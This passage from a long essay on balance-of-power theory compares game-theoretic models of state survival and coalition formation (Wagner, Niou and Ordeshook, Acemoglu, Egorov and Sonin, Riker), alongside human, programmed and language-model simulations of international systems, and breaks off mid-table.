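Conflict of interest helps the powers survive. B rescues C from A only because A's gain is B's loss. If B did not mind living under A, perhaps because they shared a religion or a ruling family, it would have no reason to stop A from absorbing C.

Wagner's finding that two to five powers can be stable, with three the most stable in one sense, therefore rests on mutual suspicion, not restraint. He also found that, for each type of system he examined, at least one distribution of power brings peace as well as survival, and that the more stable of these peaceful distributions were unequal. This fits poorly with Boulding's picture of a balance among roughly equal states, although it concerns which distributions keep the peace, not how many powers there should be.

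### Niou and Ordeshook's condition for survival

C could do better by giving A 10 per cent of R at the outset. A would then have exactly 50, B 35, and C 15 instead of 5. No one could defeat A, but B and C together could still hold it off. B would not help A attack C, because any further gain would give A a majority. Wagner's rules do not allow such gifts, but he reported that Emerson Niou and Robert Powell had each pointed out to him that a victim would prefer to make one. He added that the gift works only if B cannot respond before C completes it. Otherwise B can make C a counter-offer, and the two will join against A.

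In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) model leaders who want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Before joining an alliance, these leaders consider what game they will be playing afterwards. Niou and Ordeshook distinguish system stability, in which no state's existence is in danger, from resource stability, in which no state's resources are in danger either. System stability is closer to what Kaplan wanted from a balance of power.

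A power survives in their model if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. They call such a power "essential", a narrower use of the word than Kaplan's. An essential power can bargain for its survival when others threaten it, because its support can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Nobody has a reason to protect a power that cannot do this.

Three ways of dividing 100 units of strength show how the condition works:

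- Five powers have 20 each. Any three have 60 and any two have only 40, so every power belongs to several minimal winning coalitions. All five survive.
- Five powers have 30, 30, 30, 5 and 5. Any two of the large powers have 60, which is a majority without either small power. One large power and both small ones have only 40, which is not enough. The small powers never make a difference, so the others can dispense with them, and the five powers are really three.
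- Three powers have 60, 20 and 20. The strongest has a majority alone and can dispense with both of the others.

The two small powers in the second case would be safe if they were larger. With three equal large powers and two equal small ones, each small power needs at least half the strength of a large one, or at least 12.5 units against at most 25, so that two large powers no longer have a majority without help.

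A much weaker power can survive under other distributions. If five powers have 26, 25, 24, 23 and 2 units, the weakest can give a majority to the powers with 26 and 23, which together have only 49. It is safer than the power with 5 units among three large powers, because the other four can split 49 to 49, which makes even a tiny ally valuable. The condition depends on a power's bargaining value, which can be quite different from its size.

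A balance among four nearly equal powers is fragile. If they have 28, 25, 24 and 23 out of a total of 100, the weakest can form a majority of 51 with the strongest, and all four survive. If they have 27, 26, 25 and 22, the weakest and the strongest have only 49 together. Any two of the other three have a majority, so the weakest power is dispensable although it has more than a fifth of the total. The same can happen with six powers. If five of them have 17 each and the sixth has 15, any three of the larger ones have 51, but the sixth and two others have only 49.

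Five powers tolerate moderate inequality much better. As long as each has between 17 and 25 per cent of the total, any three have a majority and no two do, so all five survive. This is a better argument for five than the number of possible coalitions, because it shows how the number of powers affects survival. Three powers tolerate even more inequality, since all three survive whenever each has less than half. Two powers both survive only if they are exactly equal. If this is close to the sense in which Wagner found three the most stable number, the case for five must rest on something else, such as the system's ability to lose a power and still balance.

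A power can survive by this standard and still lose almost everything. In the system with 28, 25, 24 and 23 units, the weakest power could save itself from a joint attack by giving 22 units to the strongest, which would then have exactly half the total. The weakest power would keep only one unit, so it would hardly be the useful partner that Kaplan wanted defeated powers to become again.

Resource stability is much harder to achieve. In the Niou and Ordeshook model, as Polborn and Polborn summarize it, one power must control exactly half of the resources. A reached this position after C's gift, and no further gain is safe for any state that would have to help. Real states cannot measure one another's strength well enough to stop at exactly half. Even the survival condition can depend on one or two units among four powers, so it describes a tendency better than it predicts whether a particular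 state will survive.

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, derived the conditions for both kinds of stability in a system with any number of countries and concluded that both are possible. The 1986 article had drawn on cooperative game theory, which assumes that agreements are binding, so it remained unclear whether stability depended on enforceable promises. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, therefore rebuilt the model as a noncooperative game with no outside enforcement. They still found circumstances in which every state keeps its sovereignty. They claimed only that anarchy yields stability in at least one abstract world, which they compared, in the working paper *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

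### A model in which the losers disappear

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a harsher contest among the members of a junta, a small group that rules after a coup. As Polborn and Polborn describe the model, any coalition stronger than everyone outside it can always remove the outsiders. The survivors may then form a new coalition and remove more members, until one person remains or nobody can assemble a coalition whose members are all willing to attack. Those removed lose everything, and nobody can make a binding promise to spare a partner later.

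Members look ahead and refuse to join an attack if they expect their partners to remove them afterwards. The group that will last therefore forms in a single step.

The group sizes that last can be worked out by starting from the smallest. Two powers of unequal strength cannot last, because the stronger removes the weaker. Three can last if none is stronger than the other two together. Any two could remove the third, but the weaker of the pair would be the next victim, so it refuses to join the attack.

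Four nearly equal members cannot last, because three can remove the fourth and then be safe from one another. Five cannot last either, since three members still have a majority. With six, three members have about half the total strength. Unless all six are exactly equal, some three will be slightly stronger than the others, and those three can remove the rest.

Seven nearly equal members can last because three of them are too weak to remove the other four. A group of four, five or six could remove the rest, but it would then shrink to three, so the members who expect to be removed will not join it. The next size that can last is 15. In general, if a group of k members can last, it threatens any larger group in which it has a majority, so the next size that can last is 2k + 1.

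The five-actor rule does poorly in these models. Suppose that five powers have 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18 per cent of the total strength, and that the survivors will share the benefits in proportion to their strength. Each attacker wants the weakest partners it can win with, because that gives it the largest share. The powers with 20, 19 and 18 per cent have 57 per cent together, and none of them can defeat the other two combined. They remove the two strongest powers, and Kaplan's minimum system goes from five members to three in one step.

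Strength is a disadvantage in this example because it makes a power a less attractive partner. The survival of all three powers also depends on their being nearly, but not exactly, equal in strength. If they were exactly equal, any two could eliminate the third and then coexist safely, since neither could defeat the other.

### Four unequal powers that last

Larger inequalities in power can protect a group of four. Polborn and Polborn give the example of powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The total is 41, so a majority needs more than 20.5, and the strongest member falls just short.

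Nobody will join the strongest member in an attack, because any coalition that includes him is dangerous to its other members. If the other two help him remove the member with 3, he will have 20 against their combined 18 and can then remove them as well. If he removes the member with 11 or the member with 7 instead, his remaining partners will be weaker still.

The other three have 21 between them, enough to remove him. But the member with 11 would then be stronger than the remaining two, who have only 10 together, and could eliminate them. Those two therefore refuse as well, so nobody attacks and all four survive.

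Small changes can undo this arrangement. If the member with 7 rises to 9, the three weaker members have 23 against the strongest's 20. They can safely remove him, because the member with 11 could no longer defeat the other two, who would have 12 together. If the strongest rises from 20 to 22 instead, he can defeat the other three, who have 21 together. With the others fixed at 11, 7 and 3, all four last only if the strongest has more than 18 and less than 21.

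### When the stronger side can lose

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the stronger side always wins, which is a poor description of war. In Polborn and Polborn's model of three members, the outcome depends partly on chance. An attacking side with strength a defeats a defending side with strength d with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α). A larger α makes the stronger side more likely to win.

A system of three equal members is unstable in this version whenever α is greater than 1. If α is 2, two members who attack the third win with probability 4/5. If they win, each can expect half of the prize, whether they share it or fight over it at even odds. Attacking is therefore worth 40 per cent of the prize to each of them, compared with a third under peace, so the threat of betrayal doesn't deter them.

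Stable trios are rare in this model because they need large differences in strength between all three members, and fighting must be neither too predictable nor too random. Once fighting starts, one member always ends up with all the power, except in the borderline case where α is exactly 1.

An attacker does not always need a willing ally. The middle member may attack the strongest on his own, knowing that the weakest, who would have preferred peace, will join him for fear of facing the strongest alone later. Polborn and Polborn suggest that Austria or Serbia may have started the First World War expecting Germany or Russia to join in a similar way. They offer this only as a possible interpretation, because their model concerns struggles within a state.

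Polborn and Polborn's results weaken the case for three powers, but they do not support five, which Polborn and Polborn did not model. The results also depend on the assumed value of peace. The model assumes that a member who declines to attack can expect peace for the foreseeable future, so members compare war with a secure share and not with the risk that somebody else will strike first.

### Why the models disagree

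The same distribution of power can lead to quite different results under Niou and Ordeshook's survival condition and under Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's rules. The table shows the outcome of applying each to percentages that are invented, except for 49, 27, 17 and 7, which restate the case of 20, 11, 7 and 3 as percentages. In the elimination model, survivors share the benefits in proportion to their strength.

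| Strength of the powers | Survivors under the coalition condition | Survivors in the elimination model |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 35, 33, 32 | all three | all three |
| 28, 25, 24, 23 | all four | 25, 24, 23 |
| 27, 26, 25, 22 | 27, 26, 25 | 26, 25, 22 |
| 49, 27, 17, 7 | all four | all four |
| 22, 21, 20, 19, 18 | all five | 20, 19, 18 |
| 32, 30, 28, 6, 4 | 32, 30, 28 | 30, 28, 4 |

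In the last row, the powers with 6 and 4 are dispensable under the coalition condition, because any two of the large powers have a majority without them. In the elimination model, however, the strongest power is eliminated while the power with 4, the weakest, survives. The powers with 30 and 28 could not safely share the world alone, because the stronger would defeat the weaker. If they include the power with 4, it can join the power with 28 to hold off the power with 30.

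The models give different results for five powers because they differ on what a threatened power can do once an attack is in prospect. When the powers with 20, 19 and 18 per cent combine against the other two, Niou and Ordeshook allow those two to offer one of the attackers territory to change sides. With the power that has 20 per cent, they would have 63 per cent. In the elimination model, the victims have no time to make an offer and cannot give up part of what they have to save the rest, and the conflict ends only when they are removed.

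The outcome therefore depends on the speed of conquest. If the powers can see an ally growing and have time to turn on it, quick gains only make them turn earlier, as in Wagner's game. If attackers can absorb a victim before anyone reacts, the victim's only protection is the attackers' fear of one another afterwards. This fear is enough to protect three or seven nearly equal powers, but not five.

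In both Wagner's game and the elimination model, allies' inability to trust each other protects the other powers. Among three powers with 35, 33 and 32 per cent of total power, two would remove the third if they could trust each other to share the gains. Polborn and Polborn mention a later extension by Fan in which members can make an alliance credible by destroying some of their own power, so an arms reduction between two allies can endanger a third power. If the power with 35 destroys 2 units, it becomes equal to the power with 33. Neither could then defeat the other, so they can safely remove the third.

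Kaplan's rules would change the outcome in several rows of the table. Five powers that obeyed the rule against eliminating an essential actor would all survive, even when some could gain by attacking. So five could still be the right minimum for powers that habitually follow this rule. In the models, greed and foresight alone do not produce that habit among five powers unless those under threat can bargain in time.

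Models of which states survive also leave open how much war there will be. Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, noted that some scholars had claimed that war is least likely when power is equal, others that it is least likely when power is unequal, and others that the distribution makes no difference. He argued that each claim follows from some plausible set of premises about what states expect from war and from negotiation.

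History shows that three-power systems can survive without being peaceful. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines the successor kingdoms of Alexander the Great's empire in the third century BC and two periods of divided China, in the third and sixth centuries AD. It finds three-power systems more warlike than systems with two powers or with many. In these cases, the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, which fits Wagner's reasoning. But when one power declined suddenly, the other two had a strong incentive to race to seize what they could.

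Wagner's protection is weakest in such a race. Each of the two stronger powers wants to stop the other from taking everything, but the quickest way may be to take part of the victim for itself. Three old cases are too few to overturn a theoretical result about survival, but they suggest that a declining power should not count on its neighbours' rivalry to preserve much of it.

*The Balance of Power: Formal Perfection and Practical Flaws* lists several other reasons why a balance that works in theory may fail in practice. Leaders may enjoy risk and be unsure who would win, or they may be too reluctant to fight. New weapons may favour the attacker. Political or technical obstacles may prevent states from changing allies. Each weakens a step the models rely on, such as B's readiness to turn on A in time.

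Economic growth can also upset a balance without any attack. Suppose A has 45 per cent of total strength and B and C have 55 between them. If A grows 3 per cent a year faster than the other two, it will have more than half after seven years. B and C have only until then to fight A, slow its growth or find another ally, and governments that dislike war may not act in time.

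## Simulated international systems

Political scientists have also simulated small international systems. They give each member a starting strength and a set of rules, then see which members remain after a number of rounds. The members may be people, programmed nations or, in recent work, language models. They need not have the perfect foresight that the game theory models assume, so a simulation can show whether powers that overlook threats and misjudge allies still keep one another from being eliminated.

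### Games with human players

Kaplan and colleagues called their 1960 table game a device for "playing out" models and theories, since theorists often have difficulty seeing everything their assumptions imply. They did not regard it as a model of world politics. Kaplan wanted to vary more than the number of players. An experimenter could tell some players to deceive the others, or speed up some players' economic growth, and see whether the rest changed their style of play. He hoped to separate what strategy requires from what players do out of cultural habit.

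Kaplan also planned to move back and forth between the game and history. If one power swallowed all the others in one historical system but not in another, and historians traced the outcome to some difference between the two, experimenters could build that difference into the game. If the players then began to swallow one another, both history and the game would support the explanation. Kaplan thought games were probably the only tool for studying unstable systems systematically.

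The practical obstacle to testing the rule with human players is the number of games required. Suppose that all players survive in 60 per cent of five-player games and 40 per cent of four-player games. An experimenter who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false positive needs about 95 games of each size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. At several hours a game, few research groups could finish 190 games, and Kaplan's group had not used its game systematically by 1961.

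Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, ran a seven-player simulation over the Internet, which let him complete a very large number of runs in a fairly short time. Like the game theorists, he defined stability as the survival of every participant. He then compared the distributions of power during play with the number of participants left at the end. From four propositions in the existing literature he derived five hypotheses about the distribution of power, the number of actors and stability. Comparing two variables at a time gave some clear statistical results, but analysing several together gave results he did not expect.

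A simple calculation shows how easily the number of actors and the distribution of power become entangled in such a design. Suppose that seven equal players swallow one another whole, so that each survivor holds some number of sevenths of the total. When five are left, their strengths must be either 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 or 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. In both cases every player belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition, which is Niou and Ordeshook's condition for survival. When four are left, there are three possibilities:

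- With 3, 2, 1 and 1, all four players meet the condition.
- With 2, 2, 2 and 1, the smallest does not, because any two of the others have a majority without it.
- With 4, 1, 1 and 1, the strongest player already dominates.

A count of players alone cannot show that five is a safe number and four is not, because the danger also depends on how strength is distributed. If six equal players merge into four, their strengths must be 3, 1, 1 and 1 or 2, 2, 1 and 1, and all four meet the condition in both cases. A system of four that began with seven can be in more danger than one that began with six. A cleaner test of the five-actor rule would start some games with four players and others with five, with similar distributions of power, instead of waiting for players to disappear.

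Human players also respond to how a game is won. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete on a map of Europe before the First World War, with no dice and no authority above them. According to *Diplomacy and Game Theory*, a player wins by controlling more than half of the power centres, which in practice requires help from rivals who want the same thing. *Diplomacy and International Relations Theory* points out that the game has no status quo powers, because nobody wins by preserving the situation. Kaplan's actors also want to grow, but they can be content with a system in which nobody ever wins.

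Diplomacy allows draws, so a group of players can hold off a leader indefinitely. But if the survivors of a draw share the credit equally, each gets a fifth when five remain and a third when three remain. The others then gain by eliminating the weakest survivor, even if none of them expects to win outright. A game scored this way will probably end with fewer players than one that gives each survivor a fixed reward regardless of how many remain. An experimenter would have to know what the players thought they were playing for to learn anything about the minimum number of powers from such games.

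In the seven-player simulation in Van Belle's *Regime change and system stability* (2000), changes of domestic regime increased the threats to actors' survival and significantly reduced the probability that the system would stay stable. This happened even though he had designed the simulation to isolate the effects of the system as a whole. Kaplan treated domestic politics as a background condition, so a system with enough powers to satisfy his rule could still fail for reasons outside his model.

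### Programmed nations

Computers can play many more games than people, but someone has to write every rule in advance, as Donald Reinken did when he programmed Kaplan's model in 1968. The result may then follow almost directly from the rules. Suppose that five powers begin with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the total, and that in each round the strongest takes 5 percentage points from the weakest. The table compares this system with two more restrained versions. In both, a power that is down to 5 per cent loses nothing more, and the strongest takes from the next weakest instead. In the last version, the other powers also join to block any growth beyond 40 per cent.

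| Rules | Strengths after five rounds | Powers left | Does one have more than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 55, 25, 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Victims keep at least 5 | 55, 25, 10, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Victims keep at least 5, and the others block growth beyond 40 | 40, 25, 20, 10, 5 | 5 | No |

Only the last system is stable, and it will stay stable for as long as the program runs because the programmer's rules guarantee it. The same rules would also preserve three or four powers, so the run is not evidence for a minimum of five. The number of powers can matter only if the program lets each nation decide whether to help block the strongest, based on which allies it can find.

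The programmed nations in Bremer's *National and International Systems* (1970) followed much richer rules. Bremer started from the Inter-Nation Simulation, in which people made decisions for imaginary countries, and replaced the people with rules for processing information and making choices. His nations allocated resources, traded, gave aid, had diplomatic disputes and sometimes had revolutions. Arms races, economic stagnation and spirals of conflict emerged from these rules, though no rule specified them.

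Bremer created 24 systems, each with five nations. To compare them with real countries, he tested hypotheses linking three attributes of a nation to fourteen kinds of behaviour. His program agreed with the real world in about two-thirds of the relationships he examined, compared with just under half for the version with human players. This makes the program's rules more credible as a description of how nations behave, but it does not measure whether a system survives. Because every run had five nations, the results also cannot show how systems of four or six would have fared.

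The alliances in these systems could not test Kaplan's reasoning either, because Bremer set the schedule of alliance changes in advance, as one of the inputs to the experiment. An endangered nation therefore could not look for a new partner. Twenty-four runs would also be a small sample for judging stability. If systems truly failed 12 per cent of the time, all 24 would still keep their five nations about one time in twenty.

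Bremer found that the structure of his simulated systems corresponded closely to that of the European state system in the early nineteenth century. The resemblance depends on the time scale, however. If one round represented a year, the simulated systems changed much faster than Western countries had in recent years, and looked more like countries preparing for war. They fitted better if a round represented a decade. He concluded that the model was better suited to long trends than to short-term variations. This makes it useful for studying the slow loss of powers, but seriously limits its use for studying a crisis in which allies have weeks to change sides.

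In *The management of power in a warring state system*, Thomas Cusack compared how well balancing, collective security and laissez-faire preserve states in a large simulated system. Under collective security, the idealists' remedy, states agree to act together against any aggressor. Under laissez-faire, they make no effort to manage power. The results tended to favour the idealist position over the realist one, both for the survival of individual states and for the preservation of the system.

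Collective security's advantage for individual states is not surprising, because it requires resistance to every conquest. Balancing requires resistance only when a state threatens to dominate, so small conquests can go unopposed. The finding about the system is more damaging to Kaplan, because his rules are meant to preserve the system. But a simulated state follows collective security because the program assigns it that policy, and it does not have to decide whether a distant victim is worth a war. Whether self-interested states would keep fighting for distant victims is the harder question for a self-sustaining balance, and some of Kaplan's actors might even oppose collective security as a supranational principle.

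### Language models as players

Language models are a compromise between programmed nations and human players. A researcher can run them repeatedly, as with a program, without writing a rule for every situation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) varied the number of actors directly by having the models play a game with either two or three agents. He ran 20 games under each set of conditions with each of four models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini).

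In every round each agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values. From best to worst, they were attacking while the others did nothing, peace, attack on all sides, and doing nothing while under attack. Games without an attack stopped after ten rounds, but in the basic version the agents knew only that the number of rounds was unknown.

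War broke out in 65 per cent of the 80 games with two agents and in 81.3 per cent of the 80 games with three. If the games were independent trials, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty. The games are not fully independent, because they used only four models, but the main effects held within each model and when Chupilkin left out any one model.

Some of the increase comes from having another agent that might attack. If each agent had independently attacked with a probability of 41 per cent, two agents would have gone to war in 65 per cent of games and three in 79 per cent, close to the actual figure. But the agents' choices were not independent, since nearly half of the wars between two agents began with both attacking at once, compared with about a quarter if they had chosen independently. All the agents in a game ran on the same model, and some models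 attacked much more often than others. A third agent therefore changed the outcome less often, because it was most likely to attack in games where the other two would have fought anyway. If exactly half of the wars had begun with both attacking, a third agent with the same tendencies would have raised the total to 76 per cent at most.

So the extra agent could account for up to about two-thirds of the increase without any agent becoming more aggressive. The rest, around four games out of 80, is too small to support firm conclusions. The models did write more about vulnerability and striking first in their reasoning when a third agent joined. Waltz would have expected this, although a model's written reasoning may not show what led to its choice.

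The experiment measures war, not stability in the sense of Kaplan's rules. Because the game ends at the first attack, no agent conquers another, rescues a victim or turns on an ally that has grown too strong. A third agent can attack but cannot protect anyone, so the design leaves out the main benefit that balance-of-power theorists expect from additional powers. The results give some support to the view that more actors mean more wars, but they cannot show whether three actors would survive longer than two. Chupilkin himself warns against applying the results directly to states.

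Other conditions had larger effects than adding a third agent. When two agents knew that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. An agent has no future peace to protect in the last round, so it has reason to attack then. An agent that expects this has reason to attack one round earlier, and so on back to the first round. When two agents could exchange non-binding public messages, only 42.5 per cent of games ended in war. Chupilkin changed one condition at a time, so he did not test three agents that could exchange messages, two of which could have agreed to restrain or attack the third.

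## Rough parity and limited war aims

The five-actor rule assumes rough parity, meaning that no power can defeat all the others together, and limited war aims, meaning that the winners of a war stop before they destroy a major power. A system that lacks either condition can begin with five powers and still lose its balance.

### When one power outweighs the rest

If the strongest of five powers holds 52 per cent of the total strength and the others hold 12 per cent each, the only minimal winning coalition is the strongest power by itself. The other four cannot stop it even if they all stay allied, and neither could twenty states sharing the same 48 per cent. A newcomer would help only through the strength it added, and it would need more than 4 points on the same scale to push the strongest power's share below half.

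Half of total strength is a convenient threshold for when one power can defeat all the others, but it holds only if allies fight as well together as a single power would and the stronger side always wins. Allies who quarrel over strategy may be worth only 80 per cent of their combined strength, in which case a single power could defeat them with about 45 per cent of the total. If the allies fight at full strength but an attacker needs a three-to-two advantage, it must hold at least 60 per cent. A government that misjudges which case applies may resist too late or fight a war it did not need.

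The number of powers affects how easily one of them can gain a majority by conquest. If one of three equal powers conquers all of another, it has two-thirds of their combined power. One of four would have exactly half, so the other two could hold it off but not defeat it. One of five would have only 40 per cent, and the remaining three could still defeat it together. Five is therefore the smallest number of equal powers at which one can conquer another outright and still face a stronger coalition.

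This argument supports five only if the conqueror gains all of its victim's strength. If fighting or occupation wastes any of it, the conqueror in a system of four also ends up weaker than the other two together, and four powers are enough. Three are still too few, because any gain makes the conqueror stronger than the only other survivor.

### Equal or unequal powers

Rough parity does not require equal powers. Boulding described Kaplan's major states as roughly equal in size and strength, but Wagner found in his game models that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal. Wagner also distinguished bipolar from multipolar stable distributions, and thought that each type had some of the properties earlier writers had claimed for it.

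Inequality may help keep the peace because it leaves a power less room to expand before others need to stop it. Among five equal powers, A can grow from 20 to 49 per cent of total power before the others face an immediate threat of dominance, so it can fight many profitable wars first. If A already holds half, any further gain gives it a majority, so every other power has a reason to oppose it.

The same feature makes the unequal system dangerous if anything goes wrong. A power with half of the total needs only one good harvest or one lucky battle to dominate, whereas a power with a fifth can make several such gains without threatening the system. Equality therefore leaves room for small conquests, but this is no defect by Kaplan's standard, since his rules permit frequent wars. Wagner's distributions look better to someone who wants peace and can trust the powers to measure strength accurately,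 while equality looks better to someone who mainly fears accidents.

Other writers on parity have mostly asked how it affects peace. Powell (1996) lists John Mearsheimer, Quincy Wright and Arnold Wolfers among those who thought an even balance more stable, and Geoffrey Blainey, A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler among those who preferred a preponderance of power. The argument for preponderance is that the weak do not dare to attack and the strong seldom need to. Even if that is right, preponderance would not preserve Kaplan's system, because a dominant power may keep the peace long after the balance of power has ended.

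### Why winners must spare losers

When the winners spare the loser and readmit it to the system, as Kaplan's rules require, a war can shift resources among the powers without eliminating any of them. Without this restraint, each war can eliminate a power, which makes the next conquest easier because the conqueror is stronger and has fewer opponents.

After Julius Caesar's death, for example, Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus shared control of the Roman world. Octavian pushed Lepidus aside in 36 BC while Antony stood by, and five years later he defeated Antony.

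Nothing in Kaplan's model reverses such losses, since his rule about promoting a lesser state works only if a suitable one already exists. New powers come from industrial growth, the union of small states or the break-up of a large one. These causes lie outside the model, so states could follow every rule without a replacement emerging.

Kaplan admitted that nobody could say exactly when a war aim was limited, and thought there might be "vast gray areas". One possible test is whether the victors' gains give any two powers a majority of the total strength. Suppose that A and B, two of five equal powers, defeat C and share their gains equally while D and E stay neutral. If they take up to half of C's strength, they hold at most 50 per cent of the total between them. If they take more, they have a majority, and D and E can no longer stop them even with C's help. If three powers defeat C and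 share the gains equally, they can take up to three-quarters of its strength before any two of them have a majority. The same total gain therefore upsets the balance less when more victors share it.

C's survival is not enough if the other powers refuse to deal with it afterwards. With C as an outcast, a majority requires three of the other four powers, so the number of minimal winning coalitions among five equal powers falls from ten to four. This is the same number as in a system of four equal powers, even though C still has its territory and army. An outcast also has little reason to defend the existing order, and may side with the first power that tries to overturn it. These are reasons to readmit a defeated power, as the victors did with France after 1815.

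Restraint is difficult for a government in the middle of a war. Boulding pointed to an idea from later in Kaplan's book, the "metatask", which is the job of asking whether an organization has set itself the right tasks. An organization under great pressure puts all its energy into its tasks and none into its metatasks. Boulding suggested that a nation bent on victory might benefit from keeping a few people who ask whether the war is worth winning. Governments can follow Kaplan's rule about when to stop fighting only if such people have some influence on policy.

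States often stop short of destroying their enemies. Davis notes in *Post Victory Alliance Politics* that conquests tend not to accumulate over the long run, that no state has ever built a world empire, and that victors rarely divide up a defeated state and usually let it back into the system within years. This pattern fits Kaplan's rules, but it does not establish that victors spare losers to preserve the balance. Allies may not trust one another with the spoils, or conquerors may find foreign provinces expensive to govern.

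The victors' restraint may depend on something other than a balance of power. Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert*, argued that large wars against a would-be dominator undermine the assumptions behind a balance of power and give states more incentive to cooperate. Such wars tend to produce a concert, in which the major powers deliberately hold back and settle disputes together. If Jervis is right, Kaplan's powers compete as states do in a balance but treat a defeated enemy as states do in a concert, two kinds of behaviour that have often occurred separately.

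### Riker's objection

In 1962 William Riker objected that a rational winner has no reason to obey the rules that protect losers. His book *The Theory of Political Coalitions* applied many-player game theory to politics. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, describes its main assumptions. The game is zero-sum, so the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Any coalition with more than half of the total weight can act for the whole group, and its leader attracts members with "side payments", which include promises about future decisions and threats of reprisal.

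Riker derived his "size principle" from these assumptions. It holds that players form coalitions just large enough to win, because every unnecessary member would take a share of the prize from the others. The same reasoning applies to a defeated power, C, because the winners could have kept whatever they leave it. Kaplan's actors are supposed to seek gains, but the rule against eliminating a major power requires them to give some up at the end of a war.

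If five equal powers followed Riker's logic, three of them would defeat the other two and divide everything, leaving three powers with a third each. Two of those would then defeat the other. The system would fall from five powers to two in two wars, and it would stop there only because neither survivor could beat the other.

Riker found that his process of coalition-building among greedy players generally has no lasting equilibrium, and concluded that a society that works this way must be unstable. His objection therefore casts doubt on the balance of power itself, not only on Kaplan's version of it.

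His own model does bar winners from imposing a decision so harsh that the losers would rather leave the group than accept it. Members of a legislature can enforce this limit by threatening to walk out and deprive the winners of a functioning body, but a defeated state cannot make that threat because it cannot leave the international system.

Riker's account of the American presidential contest of 1825 shows how a constitution can give a defeated competitor another chance. No candidate had won a majority in the electoral college, so the House of Representatives chose the president, with each state casting one vote. Andrew Jackson had won the most electoral votes, and Riker credited him with 11 states at the outset. But Henry Clay supported John Quincy Adams, and together they had 13 of the 24 states, a bare majority. Jackson lost, but the constitution let him run again whether or not the winners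 wanted him to, and he won the next election. Under Kaplan's rule on readmitting defeated powers, states should voluntarily give one another roughly the same chance.

Richard Fagen, who reviewed Riker's book in 1963, thought that its assumptions, especially the zero-sum condition, fitted legislatures better than international politics. Wars destroy wealth, and states can value an outcome for reasons other than a rival's loss. This weakens Riker's argument but does not refute it, since two allies can still gain by dividing a third state even if the war destroys a quarter of that state's wealth.

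### Kaplan's reply and Wagner's diagnosis

Kaplan also reviewed the book in 1963. According to Damiani, he criticized its claims to generality and its reliance on rational choice, arguing that other models of coalition-building were possible and that people could base political decisions on many different values. The review was very general. It gives a reason to doubt that every winner behaves as Riker supposed, but it does not explain why a winner who cares only about power would spare anyone.

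In his 1961 article, written before Riker's book appeared, Kaplan came closer to an answer by arguing that a winner may later need the loser as an ally. But he left open how far this reasoning, rather than culture, explains restraint, and he warned that restraint could be a mistake that happened to turn out well. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by talking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. Kaplan pointed out that if they misunderstand their situation and stay silent, they may conclude from the good result that they acted rationally. Statesmen who spare their enemies could be making the same mistake, and a better-informed successor might not spare them.

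Whether A gains by sparing C depends on C's value as a future ally. Let g be what A gives up by sparing C, V what A would lose if another power later defeated it, p the chance that such a danger arises, and q the chance that C's help would then decide the outcome. A gains on average by sparing C if p × q × V is greater than g. If V is 20 points of strength and g is 5, p × q must be above one quarter. If the chance of future danger is one half, C's help would have to be decisive more than half the time.

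In a system of three, q may well be that high because C is A's only possible ally, but it is lower in a system of five, where D or E might help A instead. A's reason to spare any particular enemy therefore weakens as the number of powers grows. D and E also benefit if C survives, but A is the one that gives up the gains from eliminating it. The additional potential allies that make a system of five attractive in theory also make each power more expendable, which is an awkward result for the five-actor rule.

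Martin Shubik, the game theorist who refereed Riker's manuscript for his publisher, also thought the future was important. Damiani reports that Shubik believed much of Riker's analysis would hold without the zero-sum assumption, which describes only a limited part of political life. He thought it mattered more that political dealings continue for an indefinite time.

Wagner argued that Riker's mistake was to assume that the members of a coalition can enforce their agreements. Riker's three winners can divide two losers only if each can rely on the others to take no more than their share, and in Wagner's game no player can. Wagner rejected both other explanations, that Riker erred by assuming a zero-sum game or by failing to treat balance-of-power games as repeated.

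Riker could hardly have used Wagner's approach in 1962. Damiani points out that Riker wanted to study coalition-building as a process of moves and countermoves, but that game theorists had not yet developed the necessary tools for sequential games.

Wagner answers Riker on survival without assuming that any power cares about the system. His diagnosis gives less support to Kaplan's other aims. Suspicion among the victors may save a defeated power from elimination but leave it too weak to be a useful partner, so limited war aims remain a separate condition even if Wagner is right.

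### The less obvious conditions

Powers must also be free to choose allies regardless of ideology, since refusing an ally on ideological grounds reduces the number of possible coalitions. A revolutionary movement can do more damage than such a refusal. Kaplan asked whether a revolutionary dictator is so dangerous that other states should combine against him at once and punish his nation more than usual, or whether he can disrupt the system only when his ideology spreads and paralyses their normal responses. The extra punishment would conflict with the rule on readmitting defeated powers. If the danger is paralysis, there may still be five powers, but one or two may be too divided at home to resist him.

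The powers must want to remain separate, because two states that unite willingly reduce the number of powers by one, just as a conquest does, and a rule about sparing losers does not prevent this. The powers must also regard war as an acceptable tool, because a promise to resist a dominant power means little if no state is prepared to fight.

States must also be able to judge one another's strength, but it has no common unit of measurement, and modest errors can hide a serious threat. Suppose the leading power seems to have 45 units of strength and the others 55 together. If the others have underrated it by a tenth and overrated themselves by a tenth, each side really has 49.5, and the others have no safety margin even though they believe they do.

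Relative power must change slowly enough for the other powers to respond. If one power grows faster than the rest, the time it needs to outweigh all of them combined depends on how many there are. The table assumes that all the powers start equal and that only one of them grows, at the yearly rate shown.

| Powers | Years to a majority at 3% growth | At 10% growth | If it doubles every year |
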